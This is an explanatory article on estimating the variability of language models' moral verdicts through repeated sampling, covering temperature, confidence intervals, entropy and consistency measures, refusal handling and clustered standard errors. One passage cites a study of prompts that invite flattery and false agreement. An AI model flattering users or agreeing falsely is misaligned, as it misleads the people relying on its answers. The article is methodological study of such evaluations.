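# Measuring uncertainty in moral evaluations of language models by repeated sampling

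## How repeated sampling turns moral answers into a score

A language model may recommend one action in one answer to a moral question and the opposite action in the next answer to the same question. To measure this variation by repeated sampling, an evaluator asks the model the question many times, sorts the answers by verdict, and reports how often each verdict occurs. This is a form of Monte Carlo estimation, which uses random samples to approximate a quantity that is too hard to compute directly.

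In most audits, a model answers each question only once, according to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026). For example, *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests the advice that models give using 4,140 answers, one for each pairing of model and scenario. It does not measure how much the answers would have differed in a second run.

### Three forms of moral question

In a short example scenario, a nurse discovers that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose last night and left the mistake out of the record. The patient was not harmed, and the colleague begs her to keep quiet.

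In a forced choice, the model must choose between two actions, A (report the error) and B (say nothing). An evaluator may instead ask the model to judge what has already happened, either with a rating (how wrong was the colleague's omission, from 0 to 10?) or a blame label (who is in the wrong: the colleague, the nurse, both or neither?). *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test that presents moral scenarios as pictures with dialogue, finds that existing benchmarks mostly ask for a judgment or a choice of response. The other common form is free text, in which the model answers an open question, "What should the nurse do?", and a person or another model grades the answer against a rubric, a list of points such as whether the answer considers the safety of later patients.

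The answer format determines the possible verdicts. A forced choice allows two, plus refusal. A rating from 0 to 10 allows eleven, so evaluators often average the ratings or split the scale at a threshold. Free text must be classified before it can be counted as a verdict. Huang let models state a decision in their own words, then had a separate model label it as one course of action, the other, or no clear commitment.

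### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. If the next token decides the nurse's case, and the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, about seven calls in ten return A. If the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the verdict also depends on hundreds of earlier draws. For example, an early sentence that focuses on the colleague's career may make B more likely.

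Temperature controls this draw. AWS's *Request and Response*, a page of Amazon's documentation for Claude models, describes it as "the amount of randomness injected into the response". The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities in the nurse's case stay at 0.7 and 0.3. At T = 0.5, the software squares both numbers, which gives 0.84 and 0.16 after rescaling. At T = 0, it always takes the most probable token, so every answer is A. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), the choice of temperature shifted one model's rate of misconduct in an insider-trading scenario by up to 48 percentage points.

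Even at temperature 0, the answers can differ. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model for the same short biography 1,000 times at that setting and received 80 different texts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a very slightly different sum. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the subject's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the software fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. Different texts can still give the same verdict, and most of these differences would disappear once an evaluator had sorted the answers.

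Evaluators often cannot set the temperature of recent commercial models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 returned an error when *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) requested temperature 0, though Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 accepted it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 also rejects the setting. However, the GPT-5-series models in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* accepted a temperature of 0.7. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores a temperature set for Opus 4.7, so the temperature reported in a paper may never have taken effect.

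### From ten answers to a proportion

The evaluator wants to know the action likelihood, which is the probability that the model's answer to one wording of a scenario expresses a given action. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) estimates it by sampling and gives two reasons for not calculating it exactly. An exact calculation would add up the probabilities of every possible text that expresses the action, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Many companies also offer their models only through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on the company's servers) that hides the token probabilities.

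The evaluator first draws M answers, each in a fresh call, so that no answer can influence another. The next step assigns each answer to a verdict, by a matching rule ("the answer starts with A"), by grouping similar texts, or by asking another model. The estimate is then the share of answers with the verdict in question:

p̂ = (number of answers that express the action) / M

If seven of ten answers recommend reporting the error, p̂ is 0.7.

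Sorting the answers also requires deciding how to count those that fit no category. If one of the other three answers is a refusal, counting it as a separate verdict gives a score of 7 in 10, while dropping it gives 7 in 9, or 0.78. Huang records refusals separately from answers that take no clear side. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, excluded 37 of 3,000 calls because they had failed or returned unreadable output.

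An evaluator can compute a score by averaging the proportions over all n scenarios. Yan and colleagues instead draw five answers per question at temperature 1, keep the most frequent option, and count how often it matches the reference answer. This method treats a three-to-two split the same as five identical answers. The majority can also change from one set of five answers to the next, because a model with an action likelihood of 0.6 for one of two options will favor the other option in nearly a third of five-answer samples.

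### How far off the proportion may be

Each answer behaves like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "report" with probability p. A single toss has variance p(1 − p), and the average of M independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/M. The square root of this is the standard error, the standard deviation that the estimate would show if the evaluator ran the whole exercise many times:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/M)

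Since p is unknown, evaluators use p̂ in its place. A result of 7 out of 10 answers gives a standard error of 0.145, and 70 out of 100 gives 0.046. Halving the standard error requires four times as many answers.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* reports that six runs of 300 trials at a fixed temperature varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. The formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points for 300 trials at an even split, and six runs with that error would typically span about seven points from lowest to highest. If the published figure is the difference between the lowest and highest runs, random sampling accounts for most of it.

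The textbook 95% confidence interval, or Wald interval, runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For seven in ten, that is 0.42 to 0.98. For nine in ten, the upper end exceeds 1, the maximum for a probability. For ten in ten, the standard error is zero because p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, even though ten identical answers don't prove that the model never answers otherwise. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns against the textbook interval for proportions near 0 or 1, especially in small samples.

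The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the fault by a small change in reasoning. It keeps every candidate value of p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it computes those standard errors from the candidate itself instead of from p̂. A candidate of 0.8 has a standard error above zero even when all ten answers agree. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

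centre = (p̂ + z²/2M) / (1 + z²/M)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/M) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/M + z²/4M²)

| Answers with the verdict | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.71 to 1.09 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 1.00 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.78 |

Seven answers out of ten in favor of reporting the error are therefore compatible with a model that recommends reporting it slightly less than half the time and with one that recommends it nearly nine times in ten. Ten out of ten is compatible with an action likelihood as low as about 0.72. A model at that value would produce ten matching answers about once in 27 attempts. When all M answers agree, the lower end of the interval is M/(M + 3.84), so it takes 73 unanimous answers to raise it to 0.95.

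Simulations support the Wilson interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, generated thousands of artificial evaluations with known true values and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 data points, the textbook 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian alternative performed well even in small samples. Their data points were separate questions, and repeats of one scenario fit the coin-toss assumption even better because they share a single p. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, apply the Wilson interval to software agents' repeated runs of one task and recommend it for as few as three runs.

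### What else moves a score

The Wilson interval for one scenario covers only the variation among repeats, with the scenario, wording and model fixed. In moral tests of recent models, this variation can look small. Madur put 100 scenarios to five models three times each, with and without extended reasoning, and the yes-or-no verdict varied among the repeats on at most seven scenarios in any configuration. But a model with an action likelihood of 0.9 gives three matching answers 73% of the time, so with only three repeats, many scenarios with some real variation would have looked stable.

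Answers also vary with the wording, which includes the question template and the order of the options, and with the protocol around the question, such as whether the verdict comes before the explanation. Huang asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the resulting contrast was 0.91, where the maximum is 1. To get a figure that depends less on one phrasing, evaluators average the action likelihood over a chosen set of wordings and call the result the marginal action likelihood.

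The score also depends on the choice of scenarios, since a benchmark contains only a few hundred of the cases its makers could have written, and a different selection would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this variance from the variance among sampled answers. More repeats reduce only the latter. D'Oro and colleagues point out that how reliably a model handles one case is a different question from how well it does across cases.

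Where a model judge grades or sorts the answers, its own errors and inconsistencies enter the score.

Finally, the model behind an API may change. In 2025, according to its *Release Notes*, Anthropic lowered the default value of top-p, a setting that excludes the least probable tokens from sampling, from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models. An evaluator who relied on the default sampled from a slightly different distribution after that. Other changes are harder to establish. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes weeks of complaints from users that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse; Anthropic denied having made changes in order to free computing power for other projects. As a precaution, Huang treats the model version and the date of the calls as part of what the test measures.

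### Uncertainty about the estimate and uncertainty in the model

With 7,000 matching answers out of 10,000, the interval for the nurse's case would narrow to between 0.69 and 0.71. The evaluator would then know the action likelihood almost exactly, but the model would still recommend silence, or something else, in three answers out of ten. Increasing M reduces the standard error, which measures the evaluator's uncertainty about the action likelihood, but it doesn't remove the split in the model's answers under those settings. Entropy measures that split. It is zero when all answers agree and one bit when they divide evenly between two verdicts. A 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits, however many answers the evaluator draws.

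Statistics distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when one knows the process fully, like the outcome of the next toss of a coin whose bias is known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data or better knowledge would reduce, like not knowing the coin's bias. The evaluator has aleatoric uncertainty about the next answer and epistemic uncertainty about the value of p. The count of answers does not establish whether either term also describes a doubt in the model about what the nurse ought to do.

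Researchers interpret the spread of answers in four ways. Some treat it as the result itself, so a 70/30 split describes how the model answers. Others treat it as error in an ethics score, which should be reported with the score as a standard error and which more repeats will reduce. A third group argues that repeats capture only a small part of the variation, because changing the wording or protocol changes verdicts much more. A fourth group makes the strongest claim, that a model whose answers split on a hard case is itself morally uncertain.

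## The view that the spread of answers is the finding

Researchers who treat the spread as the finding report the whole distribution of verdicts. They consider a 70/30 split on the nurse's case a complete result, with no truer verdict that more sampling could reveal.

The case for this view starts with how people use these models. Suppose 1,000 nurses ask the model the question in the same wording. It advises about 700 of them to report the error and about 300 to say nothing. The majority verdict, "the model recommends reporting", is false for those 300 nurses.

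Hard cases give another reason to treat the spread as the finding. When thoughtful people disagree about a case, an evaluator has no reference answer, so the spread can't be an error around one. The evaluator can still compare the model's split with the split among a group of people, or with the same model's split after one detail of the case is changed. For example, changing a detail might raise an action likelihood from 0.10 to 0.22. The majority verdict would stay the same, but more than twice as many people would receive the rarer advice.

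The view also needs few assumptions. The action likelihood describes the model's outputs, so a reader can accept the number without deciding whether the model has moral beliefs or whether a split among its answers amounts to doubt.

### Measures for several wordings

Scherrer and colleagues turned this view into a set of measures. They start from the action likelihood, where p(s) is the probability of a text s:

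p(a) = Σ p(s), summed over every text s that expresses action a

The action entropy is the entropy of the answers to one wording:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over the actions

With several wordings, each wording z has its own action likelihood p_z(a). The marginal action likelihood is their weighted average, where w(z) is the weight of a wording and the weights sum to one:

p̄(a) = Σ w(z) p_z(a), summed over the wordings

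The entropy of this average, H(p̄), is the marginal action entropy. It can be high for two very different reasons. The model may give one firm answer in some wordings and the opposite firm answer in others, or it may be split within every wording. Two further measures tell these cases apart. The average entropy per wording looks only at the splits within wordings:

average entropy per wording = (1/F) Σ H(p_z)

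Question-form consistency looks at the differences between wordings:

consistency = 1 − (1/F) Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log₂ (p(a)/q(a))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The average divergence of several distributions from their own mean is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the consistency is one minus a Jensen–Shannon divergence. With two actions, it runs from 0 to 1. (With a third verdict, such as refusal, it can fall below zero, because the divergence can then exceed one bit.)

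### One scenario in six wordings

Scherrer and colleagues used three question templates. In "A/B", the model gives the letter of the preferred action. In "Repeat", it copies out the preferred action, and in "Compare", it answers yes or no to whether it prefers one action to the other. They used each template with the actions in both orders, which makes six wordings. The table shows how two invented models answer the nurse's case, with ten repeats per wording.

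| Wording | Model X: answers for reporting | Model Y: answers for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| A/B, reporting first | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| A/B, reporting second | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Repeat, reporting first | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Repeat, reporting second | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Compare, reporting first | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Compare, reporting second | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both models recommend reporting in 42 of 60 answers. With equal weights, both have a marginal action likelihood of 0.70 and a marginal action entropy of 0.88 bits. An evaluator with only these two numbers could not tell the models apart.

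For Model X, the action entropy is zero in five of the six wordings, because all ten answers agree. The answers to the remaining wording split 2 to 8, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. The average entropy per wording is therefore 0.72/6, or 0.12 bits. To compute the consistency, the evaluator measures each wording's distance from the 70/30 average. The four wordings where every answer favors reporting each lie log₂(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits away. The 2-to-8 wording lies 0.77 bits away, and the wording with no answers for reporting lies log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits away. These six distances average 0.76, so the consistency is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

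For Model Y, the entropies for the six wordings range from 0.72 to 0.97 bits and average 0.87. The answers to every wording split close to the 70/30 average, so the distances average 0.01 and the consistency is 0.99.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal action likelihood of reporting | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Marginal action entropy (bits) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average entropy per wording (bits) | 0.12 | 0.87 |
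| Question-form consistency | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Model X's answers depend on the wording, while Model Y's are split within every wording. With equal weights, the marginal action entropy equals the average entropy per wording plus one minus the consistency. Model X's 0.88 bits consist of 0.12 from splits within wordings and 0.76 from differences between them. For Model Y, the parts are 0.87 and 0.01.

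Scherrer and colleagues count a model as certain when its average entropy per wording is below 0.7 bits, roughly an 80/20 split, and as consistent when its consistency is above 0.6. The consistency threshold is strict. A model that always gives one answer in five wordings and always gives the opposite answer in the sixth scores 0.35. Scherrer and colleagues find models like Model X hard to interpret because they seem to hold a definite position that a change of wording reverses.

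### The 2023 survey

Scherrer and colleagues applied the measures to 28 models in May and June 2023, in a survey called MoralChoice. The models ranged from one with 80 million parameters to GPT-4, and all are now of historical interest. The survey's scenarios draw on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive".

In the 687 clear scenarios, one action is plainly better, like braking for a pedestrian. GPT-4 drafted these, and three annotators judged each one. In the 680 ambiguous scenarios, neither action is clearly preferable, as when a dying mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. The researchers wrote 100 of these by hand, had another model generate more from those examples, and then removed duplicates and incoherent cases. The paper gives the total as 1,767, but the two sets add up to 1,367. The version Scherrer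 and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference has the same discrepancy.

Each model answered every clear scenario five times per wording and every ambiguous scenario ten times per wording, for totals of 30 and 60 answers per scenario. The whole survey produced about 61,000 answers per model. The temperature was 1, and the measured entropies hold only for that setting. At a temperature of 0.5, the entropy of a 70/30 split that depends on a single token would fall from 0.88 to 0.62 bits.

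Most models strongly favored the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and divided their answers in the ambiguous ones. Six of the smallest models were uncertain even in the clear scenarios, and the separate measures distinguished two patterns among them. Three small OpenAI models, like Model X, were certain within each wording but changed their answer with the template or the order of the options. Two BigScience models and one Google model, like Model Y, split their answers in a similar way whatever the wording. A single accuracy score would have rated all six as poor at easy moral questions, even though the OpenAI models' problem was largely in how they handled the question format.

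More surprisingly, seven models, each large for its family, showed clear preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios, with an average marginal action entropy of 0.7 bits. Scherrer and colleagues interpret this as splits of about 80 to 20, but a model that always picks the same action in 30% of scenarios and splits evenly in the other 70% would also average 0.7 bits. Four of the seven (GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2) agreed closely on which action to prefer, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences caused this agreement, but they didn't test that.

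### Newer models and changed details

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used the same approach to measure how a model's split changes when a detail of the case changes. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, starts from 302 of the ambiguous scenarios and varies the details while keeping the actions the same. In one scenario, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation states the benefits of the killing, such as preventing further crimes. Another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the strangers with "your family".

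The researchers put the scenarios to 22 models in November 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model gave 60 answers per scenario (six wordings with ten repeats each) at temperature 1, with extended reasoning switched off. The effect of a variation is a difference between two marginal action likelihoods:

shift = p̄(rule-breaking action in the changed scenario) − p̄(rule-breaking action in the original)

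Sauter and Schirmer used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of the average shift. They drew a new sample of the same size from the existing data, with replacement, and computed its average. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

Nearly all models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and most intervals excluded zero. On average, the stated benefits had the largest effect, followed by emotional detail and then by personal closeness. Switching on reasoning for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B changed the average shifts by at most 1.5 points, apart from one drop of 5.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

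A majority verdict can hide shifts like these, but they are reliable only as averages. With 60 answers per scenario, the standard error is up to 6.5 points for one marginal action likelihood and up to 9 points for the difference between two. A shift of 10 points in a single scenario could therefore be chance. Averaged over the 138 scenarios with an emotional variation, the standard error falls to less than one point. The study acknowledges that it has no control condition with a morally irrelevant addition, so part of the shift could come from the extra text itself. However, irrelevant text would not obviously push almost every model in the same direction.

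The models were also more decisive than those of 2023. In the original scenarios, 19 of the 22 models had a median likelihood below 0.5 for the rule-breaking action. Likelihoods for Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the oldest models, often fell between 0.25 and 0.75, while those for GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct clustered near 0 and 1. Part of the contrast with the 2023 survey may come from the selection of scenarios, since Sauter and Schirmer kept only those in which annotators agreed that exactly one action broke the rule, and such cases are probably easier to decide. But this cannot explain the differences between older and newer models from the same company, because they all answered the same scenarios.

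An average over scenarios can hide this decisiveness. A model with an action likelihood of 0.5 in every scenario has the same mean as a model with a likelihood of 1 in half the scenarios and 0 in the rest. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also report the boundary mass, the share of scenarios in which the marginal action likelihood lies within a set distance of 0.5. With a distance of 0.1, the boundary mass was 17% for models under 10 billion parameters and 6.5% for models above 100 billion.

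They also compared the models with people. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the share who chose the rule-breaking action was within 0.2 of an even split in 60% of scenarios. For the GPT and Claude 4.5 models, the figure was at most 20%. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 came close to the human figure, but mostly in different scenarios. When the researchers sorted the answers into "prefers breaking the rule", "prefers keeping it" and "ambiguous", these two models matched the human category in 30% and 35% of scenarios, about what random sorting would give. So a model's answers can be about as spread out as people's because of noise that has little to do with which scenarios people find hard. The human figure also measures disagreement among people who each answered once, whereas the model figures measure variation across one model's repeated answers.

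Yan and colleagues applied the same estimator to 4,640 image-question pairs, though they scored only the most frequent option. They also ran ten models on MoralChoice. Nine scored at least 0.975 on the clear scenarios, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both at 0.999. For models of this generation, the clear scenarios leave little disagreement to measure, so the distribution of answers matters mainly in the ambiguous ones.

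### Few repeats make a model look decisive

Entropy estimated from a small sample is too low on average, whereas the errors in a sample proportion cancel out on average. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its true entropy is one bit. Five sampled answers can only split 3 to 2 (0.97 bits), 4 to 1 (0.72 bits) or 5 to 0 (zero bits), all of which give an entropy below one bit. Because one bit is the maximum for two possible answers, no sample can overestimate the entropy and offset these errors.

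For K verdicts and M repeats, the average shortfall is roughly

(K − 1)/(2M) nats

A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits. With two verdicts, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.07 bits for ten repeats and 0.14 bits for five. For an even split, averaging the entropy of every possible sample, weighted by its probability, gives slightly larger shortfalls of 0.08 and 0.17 bits. The shortfall grows with the number of possible verdicts. If a model spreads its ratings evenly over a scale from 0 to 10, ten answers will on average understate the entropy by about 0.85 bits out of 3.46.

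In the 2023 survey, the clear scenarios had five repeats per wording and the ambiguous ones had ten. The shortfall was therefore up to twice as large in the clear scenarios, which exaggerates the contrast between the two sets. The error is too small to overturn the main result, because most models answered the clear scenarios almost unanimously, and a model that always gives the same verdict has no shortfall. The bias matters more for the small models that were split on the clear scenarios.

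This underestimate of entropy also affects the consistency score. The marginal action entropy pools the answers from all six wordings, so its shortfall is only about a sixth as large as that of the average entropy per wording. Since consistency depends on the difference between the two, chance variation makes a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. A model that chooses between two actions with equal probability under every wording has a true consistency of 1, but it scores about 0.86 on average with five repeats per wording and about 0.94 with ten.

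An evaluator can add the estimated shortfall back, but the formula is only approximate for very small samples. Using equal numbers of repeats is a safer way to compare two sets of scenarios. The ambiguous scenarios have ten answers per wording, so an evaluator could pick five of them at random and recompute the entropies.

### Refusals that look like indecision

The measures assume that every answer expresses one of the two actions, so Scherrer and colleagues instructed the models not to begin an answer with phrases such as "I cannot". Some models refused anyway. The researchers left out refusals and other invalid answers, and set the action likelihood to 0.5 for any wording that produced no valid answer. Sauter and Schirmer kept this rule.

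Scoring a refusal as 0.5 gives it the same value as a random choice. If a model refuses to answer the nurse's case in all six wordings, its marginal action likelihood is 0.5, its average entropy per wording is one bit, and its consistency is 1. These are also the true values for a coin flip. A reader would conclude from them that the model is torn between reporting and silence, when it consistently declined to choose.

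Partial refusal also distorts the scores. Suppose a model recommends reporting in every A/B and Repeat answer and refuses every Compare question. It never recommends silence, but the rule gives it a marginal action likelihood of 0.83 for reporting and an average entropy per wording of 0.33 bits. If the evaluator instead counts refusal as a third verdict, the average entropy per wording is zero and the consistency is 0.08. These scores correctly describe a model whose behavior is fixed within each wording and depends heavily on the template. Under the rule, a single answer can also change the score sharply. If nine answers to a wording are refusals and the tenth recommends reporting, the action likelihood is 1, but if the tenth is also a refusal, it is 0.5.

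In Contextual MoralChoice, the 0.5 rule could even create a shift towards rule-breaking. If a model always keeps the moral rule in the original scenario and always refuses to answer once the screams are added, its likelihood of breaking the moral rule rises from 0 to 0.5, though it never recommended the killing. For most of the 22 models, fewer than 5% of answers were refusals or otherwise invalid, so this effect is unlikely to account for more than a few points of the average shift. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Sauter and Schirmer cite as an example of older, less decisive models, had a far higher rate, and some of its apparent indecision may come from the 0.5 rule.

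The 2023 survey had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Refusals were rare in the clear scenarios, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2 and three small models refused relatively often in the ambiguous ones. Counting refusals separately and computing the action likelihood from the remaining answers would distinguish the two kinds of behavior.

### The weights on the wordings

The marginal action likelihood also depends on how much weight each wording gets. Ideally, the weights would match how often users use each wording, but nobody has a good model of that. Scherrer and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst and warn that different weights can lead to different conclusions. They weighted all six wordings equally.

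For Model X, the result depends on the choice of weights. Equal weights give a marginal action likelihood of 0.70 for reporting. If the two Compare wordings together get a weight of 10%, it rises to 0.91, and if they get 80%, it falls to 0.28, which reverses the majority verdict. Model Y stays at 0.70 under all of these weights, and no weighting could move it outside the range from 0.6 to 0.8. The weights therefore hardly matter when the consistency score is high. With a low score, the marginal action likelihood partly reflects the analyst's choice of weights, and the six separate values are more informative than their average.

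Choosing templates has the same effect as choosing weights, since leaving out a template gives it a weight of zero. In the 2023 survey, most models were less certain on the Compare template than on the other two, so leaving it out would have made them look more decisive. Several models' answers also depended on the order of the options in every template. Averaging over both orders removes the bias towards one action, but a model that always picks the first option then gets a marginal action likelihood of 0.5, and only its low consistency score shows that it was never undecided.

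Both studies used only English and the same three templates, all of which dictate the form of the answer. A nurse asking for advice is unlikely to add "Respond solely with A or B", and changing the protocol can also change the verdict. These measures describe a real distribution of answers, but it is specific to the questions the evaluator chose to ask.

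## The view that the spread is error around an ethics score

Suppose an evaluator asks a model each of the 200 scenarios in an ethics test once, and scores it by the share of answers that match an answer key. If the model is somewhat inconsistent on many of the scenarios, a second run will give a different score. In roughly four pairs of runs out of ten, the two scores will differ by three percentage points or more. So if a developer reports that a new version scores three points higher, the difference may be due only to chance.

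Researchers who treat the spread as error want to know how well a model does on average, and whether it does better than another model. A 70/30 split on the nurse's case contributes 0.70 to that average, and the variation around 0.70 makes the score less reliable. To reduce this error, they average several answers per scenario, and they publish the remaining error alongside the score.

Averaging also leaves the expected score unchanged. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, contrasts it with majority voting and lower temperatures, which reduce the noise but also change the mean. Miller likewise advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

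The approach doesn't require every case to have a right answer, because an evaluator can put a standard error on any average, including the mean action likelihood of breaking a rule. But the average discards the split that the first view treats as the result, so a reader who wants both needs the split reported separately.

### Where the variance of a score comes from

Miller imagines that the scenarios are a random draw from a very large population of possible scenarios. The observed score on scenario i is then

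s_i = x_i + e_i

where x_i is the score that the model would average over endless repeats of the scenario, and e_i is the error from having only M of them. This error averages zero whatever the scenario, so it is uncorrelated with x_i and the two variances add up (the law of total variance). Averaging M independent answers divides the sampling variance of a single answer, σ_i², by M. Taking the mean over n independent scenarios divides the whole sum by n:

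variance of the mean score = (variance between scenarios + mean sampling variance / M) / n

More scenarios reduce both terms, while more repeats reduce only the second. If the model answers with a single token and the API returns the token probabilities, the evaluator can read x_i directly and the second term disappears.

For answers that either match the key or don't, σ_i² is p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability of a match. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the average of this quantity as μ − μ² − v, where μ is the mean score and v is the variance between scenarios. The average variance within scenarios and the variance between them therefore add up to μ(1 − μ), which is 0.16 for a model with a mean score of 0.80. As the model answers each scenario more consistently, more of that 0.16 is variance between scenarios, which repeats cannot reduce.

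### Two hundred scenarios with ten repeats

Suppose the evaluator draws ten answers to each of the 200 scenarios and the mean score is 0.80. The probability of a match varies across scenarios according to a Beta(4,1) distribution, which rises steeply towards 1. Half the scenarios have a probability above 0.84, and about one in sixteen has one below 0.5. The variance between scenarios is 0.0267 and the mean sampling variance is 0.1333.

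The standard error depends on the estimand. If the evaluator cares only about these 200 scenarios, their selection introduces no error, and only the sampling variance counts:

√(0.1333 / (10 × 200)) = 0.008

If the score is meant to describe scenarios of their kind, both terms count:

√((0.0267 + 0.1333/10) / 200) = 0.014

The first standard error gives a 95% interval of 0.784 to 0.816, and the second gives 0.772 to 0.828. Even with unlimited repeats, the second standard error would not fall below 0.0115.

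A common mistake is to treat all 2,000 answers as independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20/2,000) = 0.009. This is slightly too large for the mean over the 200 scenarios themselves and much too small for the mean over the wider population of similar scenarios. A 95% interval built on it would contain the population mean only about 78% of the time. Answers to the same scenario resemble each other more than answers to different scenarios do, with a correlation here of 0.0267/0.16, or one sixth, so the 2,000 answers provide only as much information about the population as 800 independent answers.

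*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight Gemini models on 350 prompts that invite flattery, false agreement or help with wrongdoing, and treated the 8,830 responses as independent. But responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set carried only about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, and intervals that ignore the correlation are about 2.3 times too narrow. Most of the responses to a prompt came from different models or were given under different instructions, so this dependence isn't limited to exact repeats.

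The error from pooling grows as models become more decisive. The table compares the Beta(4, 1) model with a Beta(0.4, 0.1) model, which has the same mean score but most of its probabilities close to 0 or 1.

| | Beta(4,1) | Beta(0.4, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between scenarios | 0.027 | 0.107 |
| Mean sampling variance | 0.133 | 0.053 |
| Standard error for these 200 scenarios | 0.008 | 0.005 |
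| Standard error for scenarios of their kind | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Standard error from pooling all answers | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Sauter and Schirmer found that many recent models are closer to the second pattern. For these models, ten repeats lower the standard error for scenarios of this kind only from 0.028 to 0.024.

The evaluator can estimate the standard error without knowing the distribution of the probabilities. The standard deviation of the 200 scenario averages, divided by √200, estimates the standard error for scenarios of their kind, and it already includes the sampling variance. To estimate the standard error for these 200 scenarios alone, the evaluator computes p̂(1 − p̂)/(M − 1) for each scenario, averages the results, divides by 200 and takes the square root. This needs at least two answers per scenario. The formula p(1 − p) doesn't apply to ratings, so the evaluator should use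 the observed variances instead. Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models applied the yes-or-no formula to fractional scores too, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

### Scenarios written as variants of one another

Miller's formula assumes that the scenarios are independent draws. Moral tests often break this assumption by including several versions of one case. Versions of the nurse's case, for example, might differ in the harm to the patient, the colleague's seniority or the reason for the mistake. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well, so five versions provide less information than five unrelated cases.

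Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, correct for this. The evaluator computes how far each scenario's score lies from the overall mean, multiplies these deviations for every pair of scenarios in the same family (including each scenario with itself), and adds up the products:

SE² = (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄), summed over all pairs i, j in the same family

If scores within a family are unrelated, the products of different scenarios cancel out, leaving the ordinary standard error. If scores within a family are identical, each family counts as a single observation.

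Suppose the 200 scenarios consist of 40 cases in five versions each, and the true scores within a family have a correlation of 0.6. The standard error for scenarios of their kind then rises from 0.014 to 0.023, and the 200 scenarios give about as precise an estimate as 77 independent ones. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on existing tests. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each text passage. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H.

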